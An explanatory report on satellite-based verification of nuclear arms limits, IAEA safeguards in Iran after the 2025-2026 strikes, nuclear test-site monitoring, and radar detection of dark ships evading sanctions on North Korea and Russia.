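Checking whether a launch tube or silo holds a missile takes very sharp images. Morić and Korda could not tell from commercial images of open submarine tubes, at 30 cm resolution, whether the five bumps inside were loaded missile canisters or protective water seals. They think 10 cm images could settle such questions in good weather. American government satellites can take images that sharp, as outsiders learned in 2019 when President Trump posted a secret picture of a failed Iranian rocket launch. The country being monitored could also help by painting the missile's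 nose a bright colour, lighting the shaft or putting radar reflectors in empty silos.

The host could load a silo a week after opening its door for a satellite pass, so the inspecting side also needs to detect loading. A Sandia National Laboratories study from 2000, which Morić and Korda cite, estimated that crews took about 12 hours to load an SS-18, a very large Russian missile. The work requires cranes, special transporters and guards, all visible from above.

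To be sure of catching a 12-hour job, satellites have to pass less than 12 hours apart. A satellite that passes once a day has a 50% chance of catching the job if it starts at a random time, and no chance if the host looks up the satellite's public orbit and starts just after it has gone. The host could also wait for cloud, so radar satellites are important because they can see through it. The host might still pass off loading as maintenance, and Morić and Korda would rely on spotting an unusual number of maintenance jobs to detect this.

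Each bomber would carry a code painted where a satellite can read it, for instance on its wings. The two sides would use the code to look up the bomber's type, home base and history in a shared database. Mobile launchers would carry codes too, or a simpler mark for each base if a code did not fit. Crews could cover the codes or marks when they went on patrol.

A character must be roughly seven pixels tall to be legible, which is about two metres at 30 cm resolution. A bomber has plenty of room for characters that size, but a launcher about three metres wide has room for only one row. A cheater could paint the same code on two aircraft and keep one in a hangar, and satellite images would reveal the duplicate only if both aircraft were outside at the same time.

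Radar satellites would watch the air bases in all weather, and software would find the aircraft in each image, sort them by type and count the bombers. Once the sky cleared, the system would direct a sharper optical satellite to the same aircraft, and people would read the codes and compare them with the declared locations. Morić and Korda illustrate the first step with images that the German radar satellite TerraSAR-X took of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base, in 2020. The software marked what had moved between passes and counted and classified the planes and helicopters.

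Software is much better suited to this job than to searching for hidden sites, because the targets are not rare. Suppose a base has 40 aircraft, 10 of them bombers, and a detector recognises 95% of the bombers and mistakes 5% of the other aircraft for bombers. On average it reports 9.5 real bombers and 1.5 false ones, a precision of 86%. In the earlier example of a search across a million tiles, precision was only 1.9% even though the false-alarm rate was fifty times lower. A treaty count still has to be exact, so people would need to check it. Some differences between aircraft are also too small for radar to show. Nuclear-capable B-52s have a fin about 30 cm long on each side of the fuselage that the conventional ones lack, and at the best commercial resolution each fin is only one pixel long.

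The table lists the resolution each check needs. Morić and Korda give 1.2 to 2.5 m for open doors and 2.5 to 4.5 m for loading equipment. These figures are separations on the American interpretability scale, so the table halves them to get pixel widths.

| Check | Pixel width needed, roughly | Commercial images sharp enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment that loads a silo | 1.2 to 2.2 m | Yes |
| An open silo door | 0.6 to 1.2 m | Yes |
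| Reading a code two metres tall | 30 cm | Yes, in good conditions |
| A missile inside an open silo | 10 cm | Not reliably |
| Exposed warheads | 10 cm or finer | Not reliably |

The three-metre images that revealed the Chinese silo domes appear sharp enough to show loading equipment under the original figures, but they are too coarse under the corrected figures, which are half as large.

The plan also covers warheads in storage and short-range nuclear weapons, which New START left out. Russia has an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 short-range weapons and the United States about 200. The storage sites would be sealed and the roads monitored with radar. A radar satellite records each echo's strength and its phase, the point in the wave's cycle at which the echo returns. The phases from two passes match where the ground has not changed, so a truck's tracks show up as a mismatch even if no satellite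 imaged the truck. Compacted sand on the road or metal chains laid across it would make the traces clearer. Morić and Korda accept that a state could still move a few weapons undetected.

### Counting warheads from orbit

Warheads are the hardest to count. Under the plan, the inspecting side would choose a missile, and the host would remove the cover from its front section so that a satellite could photograph the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry the warheads.

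An American re-entry vehicle is about 55 cm wide at the base, so it would span barely two pixels in a commercial image at 30 cm resolution and five or six at 10 cm. Up to ten of them may stand close together. A 1996 US government table, reprinted by Morić and Korda, lists 3 cm as the resolution needed to describe nuclear weapon components, a level of analysis that includes counting equipment. Counting re-entry vehicles that the owner has deliberately uncovered is easier than describing components, but nobody has shown publicly that it works from orbit.

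New START inspectors saw warheads only under covers, and Russian inspectors complained that the hard covers on American submarine missiles could hide extra warheads. Morić and Korda think that satellites would need no covers, because they could not measure the warheads' cones from hundreds of kilometres away. This seems too optimistic, since an image sharp enough to separate the cones would also show their width to within about ten centimetres.

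A satellite cannot tell a real warhead from a dummy, whereas inspectors on the ground could use radiation detectors to check an object that the host had declared to be non-nuclear. Morić and Korda argue that counting the cones still gives an upper limit on the number of warheads, because a missile showing three cones carries at most three. They add that a host has little reason to pass off a dummy as a warhead.

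The reply is sound as far as it goes, because a state that wants to exceed a cap has to show fewer warheads than it has, and dummies raise the count. Decoy aircraft also don't help a state hide bombers from a count. The important question is whether the host can show fewer weapons than it has.

The host needs time to take the cover off before the satellite arrives, and the crew may be able to use that time to lift out a warhead, then put it back afterwards. New START inspectors guarded against this by keeping the front section in view throughout. According to Morić and Korda, by the time the host found out which missile had been chosen, it would be too late to change anything. But it is hard to see how the host could have enough time to remove the cover and too little to remove a warhead, unless a camera watched the crew. Morić and Korda do suggest cameras, but for the storage sites.

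Each display also covers only one missile. If a state had 400 missiles and had put extra warheads on 20 of them, ten random checks a year would have a 40% chance of including at least one of the 20, and thirty would have an 80% chance. The benefit of more checks favours remote ones, since they disturb a base less than a visit does and governments might accept more of them.

The alternative is to assign a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, in the spirit of SALT II, so that nobody has to uncover missiles for inspectors. New START already did this for bombers, which counted as one warhead each whatever they carried. For missiles, the difficulty is choosing the number. The American Minuteman III can carry three warheads and now carries one. With 400 deployed, counting three per missile would give 1,200 warheads instead of the actual 400. Counting one per missile would match today's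 force but would miss any warheads the United States put back.

### A finding reached without inspections

The best evidence that remote monitoring can work comes from the final years of New START. In January 2025, the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) assessed "with high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024. By then there had been no inspections for years and no data exchanges for almost two years. Morić and Korda conclude that the United States could detect significant violations without Russian cooperation, particularly those involving missiles and bombers.

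The same report's assessment of warheads was much less certain. It stated that Russia had probably been close to the limit and "may have exceeded" it by a small number during parts of the year (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*).

Russia's last published numbers help explain the difference. In March 2022 it had 526 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,474 deployed warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. Russia would have had to deploy another 175 missiles and bombers to break that limit, which would have been very hard to hide. It could have broken the warhead limit by adding just one warhead to each of 77 missiles. High confidence that there was no large-scale breach therefore comes partly from how far Russia was below the launcher limits.

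The finding also rested on more than satellite images. National technical means include intercepted signals, and American analysts started from a decade of inspections and Russian data, a baseline that gets older every year. An earlier State Department report warned that American confidence would decline over time without the treaty's verification measures. The Deep Cuts Commission (2023), a group of American, German and Russian arms control experts, expected the same decline for warheads but thought each side could keep counting missiles, launchers and bombers with fairly high confidence. There is no Russian equivalent of Katayev's note to show whether the American assessment was right.

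### Since the treaty expired

In September 2025, President Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. Trump first said this sounded like a good idea, then turned it down. Two days after the treaty ended, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. A senior State Department official denied any informal agreement to observe the limits, according to *No ‘gentlemen’s agreement’ with Russia on expired nuclear treaty* (2026).

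On 11 February Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then made a unilateral pledge that Moscow would observe New START's limits for as long as it saw Washington doing the same (Isachenkov 2026, *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*). The pledge includes no verification measures, and Russia judges American behaviour using its own satellites and other intelligence sources.

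Those sources are least useful for detecting the change that Russia says it fears most. In July, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said that the United States had not announced any increase in warheads but was ready to use its "return potential", according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Гатилов* (2026). The phrase refers to warheads that the United States removed from its missiles and stored. Putting them back would not change the number of silos, submarines or missiles.

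On 19 November 2026, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026), and there were still no negotiations in any format. On 5 December, Lavrov said that returning to the old arrangements would hardly be useful and that Russia could not ignore the British and French arsenals (Kommersant, *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США*, 2026).

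New START's promise of non-interference ended with the treaty. In late 2025 the two sides were still notifying each other of ballistic missile launches, under a separate 1988 agreement. But if either government now covered a silo with a tent while its crews added warheads to the missile, it would not break any agreement on strategic forces.

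## Watching Iran's nuclear sites without access

American analysts could judge Russia's missile numbers without inspectors because silos, submarines and bombers are too big to hide. In Iran, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to account for uranium, which can be stored and processed in tunnels. Since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran has kept inspectors out of all the facilities damaged that month. It is still bound by its safeguards agreement, which requires it to declare its nuclear material and let the IAEA check it. At the most important sites, the agency has had little except commercial satellite images to work with.

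### What the agency normally uses images for

A state under full safeguards reports its nuclear material and the design of its facilities to the IAEA. Most such states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which requires them to describe the buildings on their nuclear sites and gives inspectors access to more places. Analysts compare satellite images with these declarations. The IAEA Bulletin (2016) describes them drawing up site plans from the images. If an image shows a building that isn't in the declaration, the IAEA has reason to ask the state about it. Inspectors also study images before a visit to learn the site's layout.

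The agency also looks for new construction. Under the current reporting rule, modified Code 3.1, a state must submit design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. An older rule required it only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. Iran stopped applying the current rule in February 2021, and the IAEA maintains that Iran cannot drop it unilaterally. If Iran were right, it would not yet have to declare a half-built plant. Either way, the agency may first learn of such a plant from a satellite image.

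According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), staff weigh satellite images against inspection results, laboratory samples, readings from remote equipment and trade data, and a group of specialists evaluates each state. Karen Steinmaus, who headed one of the agency's analysis sections, told the IAEA Bulletin that commercial imagery was very important "especially regarding places where the IAEA does not have access".

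### What software does and what analysts do

The IAEA's own documents describe a modest role for software. Programs collect articles and other open-source items, and an analyst validates each one and decides whether it is relevant. The agency reported progress in using machine learning for this work, along with more continuous monitoring alerts. Staff can also stream images online and pick the most useful ones, including radar images, from a supplier's catalogue.

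*Semantic Segmentation with Deep Learning for Safeguards Imagery* (2022), by IAEA staff members Amy Larson and Marc Laffite, describes a program that labels each part of a satellite image as building, road, water and so on. Comparing these labels with the state's declaration shows where the infrastructure has changed. Larson and Laffite trained the program on medium-resolution images from satellites that pass often, and intended it as a first screening for analysts.

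The IAEA uses machine learning to help process large datasets, including satellite imagery, according to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the US government's Oak Ridge laboratory. But the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists the analysis of radar, thermal and multispectral images among 17 top priorities for which it needs outside support. The agency's regular budget pays for inspections, while new tools depend heavily on contributions from member states.

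The agency's clearest success with deep learning has been with surveillance footage rather than satellite images. Inspectors may now use deep learning to review footage from cameras inside seven facilities in Canada.

An analyst can examine about 100 square kilometres of sharp imagery a day, according to Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024), the announcement of a seminar on automating image analysis. At that rate, one person would need 45 years to look at all of Iran once, but the known nuclear sites are small enough for analysts to check by eye. Software can count ships, aircraft and railcars, but Stanford's researchers knew of no automatic way to tell whether a site is making weapons. In its February 2026 report on Iran, the IAEA attributed its findings to "the analysis of commercially-available satellite imagery" and did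 not mention software.

### Trucks at a tunnel entrance

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan, in central Iran. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began attacking Iran that day. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors.

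Iran then let inspectors back into some undamaged facilities, starting with the Bushehr power plant in August. It gave no access to the eight damaged ones or to the new plant, which it had declared. In November, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) stated that the agency did not know the new plant's precise location, whether it held nuclear material, or whether the bombs had hit it.

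The most urgent question was what had happened to the enriched uranium. By the IAEA's estimate, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began, meaning 60% of it was uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in a bomb. Weapons generally use uranium enriched to about 90%. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that the stockpile would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further, by an IAEA yardstick. The agency aims to verify such material every month.

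On 6 February 2026 the agency wrote to Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. It asked to inspect the tunnels as soon as possible. In safeguards, imagery is supposed to provide grounds for a visit. Iran replied the same day that normal safeguards were "untenable" in the circumstances.

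Three weeks later, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reported that analysts had also seen activity at the bombed enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. Without access, the agency could not confirm "the nature and purpose of the activities". Vehicles at a tunnel could belong to crews clearing rubble, guards, or people moving uranium.

Images could not settle the question because a few ordinary trucks could carry all of the uranium, and a truck with a covered load looks the same from above whatever it carries. Iran kept the 440.9 kg as uranium hexafluoride, a compound that is solid at room temperature and that centrifuges process as a gas. In that form it weighs about 650 kg and takes up about 130 litres. It needs more space in transport because Iran has to divide it among small containers, well apart, to prevent a chain reaction.

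### Quiet sites after the second attack

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped its inspections. Satellite images showed the damage well. According to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), analysts saw on 3 March that the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz were damaged. Later, two days after Iran reported an attack on a heavy water plant at Khondab, they found severe damage there. They also identified a damaged structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr. All of these were buildings above ground, and for Khondab the agency could compare the images with Iran's report.

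In a report issued to its board on 4 June, the IAEA said it could give no information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. A diplomatic source told AFP that the agency had seen "no more movement" at key sites such as Isfahan and Natanz since the war began, according to Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*.

These statements are compatible. The uranium might still be in the tunnels, and Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said in March that he believed a significant amount of it was. He based this on where the uranium was last known to be and on the fact that nobody had seen it leave. Iran may also have moved some of it before the first bombs fell. According to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, Iran told the agency as the strikes began in June 2025 that it had taken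 "special measures" to protect its nuclear material and equipment, and promised to explain them later.

An image showing no activity is stronger evidence when satellites pass often or when any movement would leave a trace. A satellite that passes once a day can easily miss a truck that comes and goes within a few hours. Earth piled across an entrance makes such visits easier to detect, because a vehicle cannot get through until someone digs the earth away, and a satellite can see the gap days later. Ynet's *Iran's 'insurance policy'?* (2026) shows new earth banks on the roads to the tunnels at Fordow. Analysts have used the same kind of evidence at Iran's missile bases, where CNN counted 50 reopened tunnel entrances among the 69 that bombing had blocked.

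The supply of images also became less certain. In April, the satellite company Planet told customers that it would withhold images of Iran and the wider conflict area indefinitely. It was acting on a US government request to all image suppliers, and had already been delaying these images by 14 days, according to CGTN's *US satellite imagery firm restricts distribution of Middle East conflict images* (2026). Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data* (2026) reports that in July the European Union also agreed to a US request and began delaying its free Sentinel images of part of the Sea of Oman by 24 hours. Private researchers still received images of Iranian sites from late June and November. But a monitoring agency that buys its images can lose access to them at the request of a government that is a party to the war.

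By November the agency knew no more about the new enrichment plant than it had a year earlier. In a confidential report on 13 November, it repeated that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, and said it was "increasingly concerned" about the lack of access, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in the Isfahan tunnels. The Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group in Washington that tracks Iran's nuclear programme, had reached the same view in its *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*. Images can show the mountain and its entrances but can't confirm that there is an enrichment plant inside.

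### Digging without a known purpose

Since at least 2020, Iran has been digging under a mountain near Natanz that analysts call Pickaxe Mountain. Iran has linked the site to its enrichment programme, and IAEA inspectors have never been inside. The Institute for Science and International Security considers it a possible place to rebuild any part of the centrifuge programme, from making components to enriching uranium.

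The institute published images from late June 2026 that showed vehicles on the roads to the western tunnel entrances, and inferred that work inside was continuing. The inference is reasonable after six years of construction, but the images show the traffic, not the work itself. The further claim that the tunnels could hold an enrichment plant is only about their size, and the images do not show that Iran has installed centrifuges there.

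This digging became a compliance question because Iran promised the United States in a memorandum to "maintain the current status quo of its nuclear program". Ynet quotes the institute's view that the promise should rule out construction at any nuclear-related site, including Pickaxe Mountain. Iran could answer that the digging was part of the status quo because it was already under way when Iran signed. Better images would not settle this dispute, because it is about what the promise means.

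The reports of quiet at the key sites in June therefore did not mean that construction had stopped everywhere. A second mountain complex, at Behjatabad, lies between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. According to i24NEWS's *Satellite images reveal the rapid construction of an underground site in Iran* (2026), the institute used older images to date each stage of the work:

| Date | What the images show at Behjatabad |
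|---|---|
| December 2025 | The first land clearing |
| April 2026 | Excavation |
| June 2026 | Construction in other parts of the site |
| November 2026 | What may be a perimeter fence, which could enclose about 49 square kilometres |

This is a detailed construction history of a site that no outside inspector has visited. The institute suggested that the site might be military, perhaps for missiles, because of its location, its apparent security and the speed of the work, but stated that the images did not establish its purpose or any link to the nuclear programme. A missile base there would not break Iran's safeguards agreement, but Iran would have to declare an enrichment plant. The tunnel entrances to the two kinds of site can look much alike from above.

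### Four nuclear test sites

Iran is an unusual case because war damaged its sites and it stopped cooperating. For a calmer comparison, Open Nuclear Network's *Strengthening Nuclear Test Ban Monitoring and Verification* used commercial images and other public information to study four nuclear test sites between July 2023 and March 2024. It found maintenance at all of them, but no sign that any of the four states was about to carry out a nuclear test.

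| Test site | What the images showed | What remained in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Punggye-ri, North Korea | Maintenance, with a few vehicles and people and minor activity at one restored tunnel | A test might need no major further work, so there might be little warning |
| Novaya Zemlya, Russia | Modernisation, and at least six tunnels that looked usable from outside | Whether small experiments were taking place inside |
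| Nevada, United States | Modernisation consistent with published American policy | Whether an underground blast was conventional or a small nuclear experiment |
| Lop Nur, China | A new horizontal tunnel, vertical drilling and possibly the start of another underground facility | What the new work was for |

The doubt about small experiments applies to all four sites. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, prohibits every nuclear explosion. On the American reading, it allows subcritical experiments, which produce no self-sustaining chain reaction, and bans supercritical ones, which produce one, however briefly. Both kinds can take place in the same tunnel, with the same trucks and cables outside. Images are therefore most useful for detecting preparations for a large test, and nearly useless for determining whether a small experiment is banned.

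Images are also easier to interpret where a state publishes information about its work. In Nevada, the analysts could compare the images with American statements. At Lop Nur, they saw more new digging but could not establish its purpose. The Open Nuclear Network concluded that images can support official statements or cast doubt on them, but usually leave other explanations possible.

Nuclear tests are easier to detect than enrichment in one respect, because a large underground explosion shakes the ground and an enrichment plant produces no such signal. The test-ban organisation's worldwide network of seismic stations can detect an explosion whether or not a satellite saw the preparations. A reactor gives off a lot of heat, and the Stanford HAI researchers used thermal and optical images, with other public information, to conclude that a dormant North Korean reactor was probably running again.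 A small centrifuge plant uses little power and needs no cooling tower, and if it were underground, rock would hide most of its heat. The best evidence of secret enrichment is uranium dust, which inspectors collect on site by wiping surfaces.

### Records that pictures cannot replace

Inspectors measure a state's uranium once, then seal the containers and leave cameras running so that they do not have to reweigh all of it at every visit. If the seals are intact and the cameras show nothing unusual, the earlier measurement still holds. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge", and in November 2025 it reported having lost it for the uranium at Iran's damaged facilities.

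A satellite archive cannot fill the gap. It can show that a truck stood at the entrance one morning, but not what the truck carried or what happened between images. In Ukraine, monitoring equipment inside nuclear facilities transmits data remotely, and the IAEA says this helped preserve continuity when war kept inspectors away. Iran's damaged facilities have provided no such data.

In February 2021, inspectors lost access to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges, so the agency could not say how many Iran had even before the bombing. If it found a tunnel big enough for an enrichment plant, it would not know how many centrifuges Iran had available to install there.

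The IAEA says that it can re-establish the uranium inventory only from Iran's reports and the agency's own verification. Even then, some uranium might remain unaccounted for. The IAEA's figure for Iran's most highly enriched uranium before the attacks is 440.9 kg. If inspectors returned and found 395 kg, the missing 46 kg, roughly one weapon's worth, might be under rubble at Fordow, or Iran might have moved it to another site or enriched it further. About 8 kg of the difference might never have existed, because inspectors had verified only 432.9 kg before the attacks and the agency estimated the rest.

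## Finding ships that evade sanctions

Coal and oil leave a country in ships, which stand out on open water, whereas a few trucks could carry all of Iran's most enriched uranium unnoticed. In 2017 the UN Security Council banned North Korea from exporting coal, iron ore and seafood, and it also caps the country's imports of refined oil. The resolutions bind every UN member, so watching ships is one way to check whether states comply. Governments use similar methods against tankers carrying Russian oil, although those sanctions come from the European Union, Britain and the United States rather than the UN.

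Larger commercial ships carry a transmitter for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts their identity and GPS position to help prevent collisions. Satellites and shore stations pick up the messages, and tracking services publish them. A crew that wants to hide its ship's activity can switch the transmitter off, which makes the ship a dark vessel, or broadcast false information. Radar satellites detect ships regardless of what they broadcast, so their images can be used to check the AIS data.

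### Matching ships to signals

The largest public comparison of radar images with ship signals comes from Global Fishing Watch, an organisation in Washington that maps fishing, and several universities. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, analysed images from the European radar satellites Sentinel-1 for 2017 to 2021, together with 53 billion AIS positions. The images covered about 15% of the ocean, mostly near coasts, where more than three quarters of industrial activity takes place. The method works as follows:

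1. A formula looks for bright spots. It flags a pixel if its brightness exceeds the average of the surrounding water by more than *n* standard deviations. The group set *n* between 14 and 24, depending on the satellite and the year.
2. A neural network examines a small tile around each bright spot, decides whether it contains a real object and estimates the object's length. In tests it recognised objects correctly 97.5% of the time, and its lengths were typically off by 22 metres, about one pixel.
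3. The program discards objects that stay in one place from image to image, such as oil platforms and wind turbines.
4. It estimates where each broadcasting ship was at the moment of the image, because the messages rarely arrive at exactly that time. For this it uses 1,296 probability maps for different types of ship, speeds and time gaps.
5. It scores every possible pairing of a ship in the image with a broadcasting ship. The score multiplies the probability that the broadcasting ship was at that spot, the probability that the radar would have detected it, and a factor for how well the two lengths agree. The program accepts the best pairings first.
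6. Any ship in the image that is left without a partner counts as "not publicly tracked".

Suppose a 180-metre cargo ship heading north at 10 knots broadcasts its position ten minutes before the satellite passes. In the image, it should be about three kilometres north of that position. If the radar shows an object roughly 180 metres long there, the program can match it to the signal. If the only object there is 50 metres long, the program will probably leave both the object and the cargo ship's signal unmatched.

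Paolo and colleagues found about 63,300 vessels in the area at any given moment. A second network separated fishing boats from other ships with about 90% accuracy, using each vessel's estimated length and its surroundings, such as water depth and distance from port. Between 72% and 76% of the industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, compared with 21% to 30% of transport and energy vessels such as freighters and tankers. The ranges come from different assumptions about how many of the untracked vessels were fishing.

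The share of untracked vessels depends heavily on the place and the kind of ship. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, an earlier study that developed the matching method, found that untracked vessels accounted for 35% of longline fishing activity north of Madagascar but only 10% in an area of the Pacific.

### Where errors enter

The radar detects more than 95% of ships over 50 metres long and around 80% of those between 25 and 50 metres, but its detection rate falls steeply for smaller ships. Rough seas make small boats harder to detect because waves brighten the water around them in the radar image. Paolo and colleagues could measure the detection rate only for ships that were broadcasting their positions, because the locations of the others were unknown. Wooden boats reflect radar poorly, so the true rate for small dark vessels may well be lower. Coal carriers and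 oil tankers are large steel ships, so their size hardly limits detection.

Other limits matter more for sanctions. The detection rate drops when ships are less than a kilometre apart, and ships passing cargo to each other at sea lie side by side. The method ignores the first kilometre from the shore, so it misses ships loading at a pier. It also discards stationary objects, including ships that stay at anchor for a long time. The two satellites together passed over most coasts only about every six days, so a transfer that took a day had roughly a one in six chance of appearing in an image.

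False detections are rare by comparison. A bright object can produce a radar "ghost" a few kilometres away, and a car on a coastal motorway can appear in the sea because its speed shifts its position in the image. The group filtered out both. It then counted unmatched objects in remote waters, where few ships sail and most of them broadcast, and concluded that at most about 2% of all detections were false. The 2017 search for Chinese missile sites had a far higher share of false detections, partly because missile sites are much rarer than ships and a crowded coast is a busier background than water.

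Matching ships in the images to AIS signals is less reliable. A ship that broadcasts correctly will look dark if satellites receive AIS poorly in its area or if a government restricts data from shore stations. Paolo and colleagues warn that this applies to most of the untracked transport and energy vessels in Asia. False positions can make dark ships appear to be broadcasting. The group calculated that 17 million broadcasting ships should have appeared in the images and loosened the score threshold until it had 17 million matches. Some of those signals probably came from ships that were somewhere else, in which case the program gave their identities to dark ships.

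Even a correct finding that a ship is dark is weak evidence that it is evading sanctions. Not every vessel has to carry AIS, and the rules vary by country, size and activity. Paolo and colleagues estimate that about 30,000 untracked vessels were in the area at any time, of which 23% to 37%, or roughly 7,000 to 11,000, were not fishing boats. FleetLeaks' *Spain Boards Suspected Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker in Arabia* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the EU had sanctioned nearly 700 vessels of Russia's "shadow fleet", ships that carry oil in evasion of sanctions. *We tracked a ship in North Korea's shadow fleet* (Hastings, Hasani and Goh, 2026) puts North Korea's fleet at up to 750. If all 1,450 ships had been dark at the same moment, they would have made up only 13% to 21% of the untracked ships that weren't fishing boats. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different years,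 and it errs on the high side because many sanctioned ships broadcast most of the time.

### Illegal fishing off North Korea

Dark vessels are much stronger evidence of a violation in waters that are closed to them. After September 2017, UN Security Council resolutions prohibited foreign fishing in North Korean waters. Park, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Illuminating dark fishing fleets in North Korea*, used four kinds of satellite data to count the boats that went there anyway.

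Most of the boats were pair trawlers, which drag one net between two boats. A pair sailing in parallel makes a distinctive pattern, and the group trained a neural network to recognise it in three-metre images from Planet covering 22 days. After the network located the fleet, the group ordered sharper 72 cm images to confirm what the boats were, and used radar to check their size and position. The group found the second kind of boat, which attracts squid with lamps, in low-resolution images taken at night. Chinese lighting vessels carry up to 700 bulbs and small North Korean boats carry between 5 and 20, so brightness was enough to tell most of them apart.

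| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair trawlers, at least | 796 | 588 |
| Lighting vessels, at least | 108 | 130 |
| Estimated days of fishing | 91,400 | 67,300 |
| The same, as a share of the days implied by South Korean Coast Guard counts | 70% | 91% |
| Estimated squid catch | 101,300 tonnes | 62,800 tonnes |
| Estimated value | $275 million | $171 million |

The Coast Guard had counted Chinese vessels crossing into and out of North Korean waters, so Park and colleagues could check their satellite counts against independent data, which few satellite studies can do. The satellite counts were lower, as expected given cloud and incomplete coverage. The catch estimate is less certain, because Park and colleagues assumed that these boats caught squid at the same rate as smaller boats in nearby waters.

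The group relied on two sources to establish that the boats were Chinese: South Korean inspections, and the tracks of the few trawlers that broadcast their positions, which led back to Chinese ports. The images did not establish this. The group matched 140 of the broadcasting trawlers to boats in the images.

The paper argues that the fishing broke the rules whether or not a government had authorised it. If neither government had approved it, the boats were fishing illegally. If one had, that government was violating UN sanctions. China denied the second possibility. The satellites could therefore show that someone had broken a rule, but not whether it was the crews or a state, which is what matters for verification.

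Sanctioned ships linked to North Korea made 25 calls at foreign ports in 2025, up from four in 2019, although the number of such ships had hardly grown, according to Lloyd's List's *North Korea's sanctioned fleet more active after UN watchdog goes dark*. Suspected ship-to-ship transfers reached 91 in 2025, the most in 11 years. South Korea's intelligence service estimated that North Korea exported 1.5 million tons of coal that year and imported more than seven times the refined oil it was permitted, according to a lawmaker cited in Yonhap's *N. Korea exports 1.5 mil. tons of coal in 2025 despite sanctions* (2026).

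### False signals

A ship in international waters normally has two identification numbers. The International Maritime Organisation (IMO) number stays with the hull for life and must be visible on it. The flag state issues the Maritime Mobile Service Identity (MMSI), which works like a telephone number and can change with the owner. A crew can falsify both numbers and the ship's position in its broadcasts. Matching these signals to radar images detects only some of the falsifications.

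| What the ship does | Result of the matching | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Switches off its transmitter | A ship without a signal | The radar image itself, though not which ship it is |
| Broadcasts a false position | A ship without a signal in one place, and a signal without a ship in another | An image of either place |
| Broadcasts another ship's identity from its real position | A normal match, if the two ships are of similar length | A sharp image of the hull, or the same identity turning up in two places |
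| Broadcasts truthfully while carrying banned cargo | A normal match | Images of the loading, or an inspection |

The oil tanker New Konk, whose history Hastings and colleagues reconstructed, used the first three. It was built in Japan in 1991. A photograph from June 2019 shows it transferring oil at sea to another tanker, the Vifine. Both ships belonged to companies that had registered in the same month at the same address in Hong Kong. That October the New Konk stopped using its own identification numbers, and in 2020 it broadcast the MMSI number of a tanker called the Mouson 328. In satellite images, UN investigators found a ship that was using this identity but had the New Konk's shape and dimensions. The New Konk later went to a Chinese shipyard, where its red deck became green, and left with a new name and another number.

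In April 2023 the tanker's signal disappeared in the East China Sea and came back ten days later off the coast of southern China. A satellite image from 8 April showed the tanker in Sansha Bay, and Hastings and colleagues concluded that it had never left. It broke down later that year in North Korean waters. Its identity was broadcast again in the South China Sea in June 2025, but almost certainly by another ship, according to The News Minute's *We tracked a North Korean dark ship*, a reprint of the same investigation.

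People did this work by comparing hulls, company records and old photographs. The team is now building a database of ship movements and using machine learning to look for patterns that suggest a ship belongs to a shadow fleet. Software should be well suited to detecting false position broadcasts, because some show physically impossible movements, such as a tanker sailing across land.

Ships can also broadcast their true positions as part of a deception. Sokolin (2026), in *Uptick in North Korean ships at Russian port suggests coal smuggling scheme*, reported that at least 13 North Korean ships, several of them under sanctions, had broadcast their positions near a coal terminal in Russia's Far East over the previous month. A search for dark vessels would have missed all 13 because they were broadcasting. Sokolin suspects that the visits help to conceal exports of North Korean coal.

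### The UN panel and what replaced it

From June 2009 to April 2024, a Panel of Experts collected evidence for the Security Council committee that oversees the North Korea sanctions. It published two reports a year, according to the UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation/Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025).

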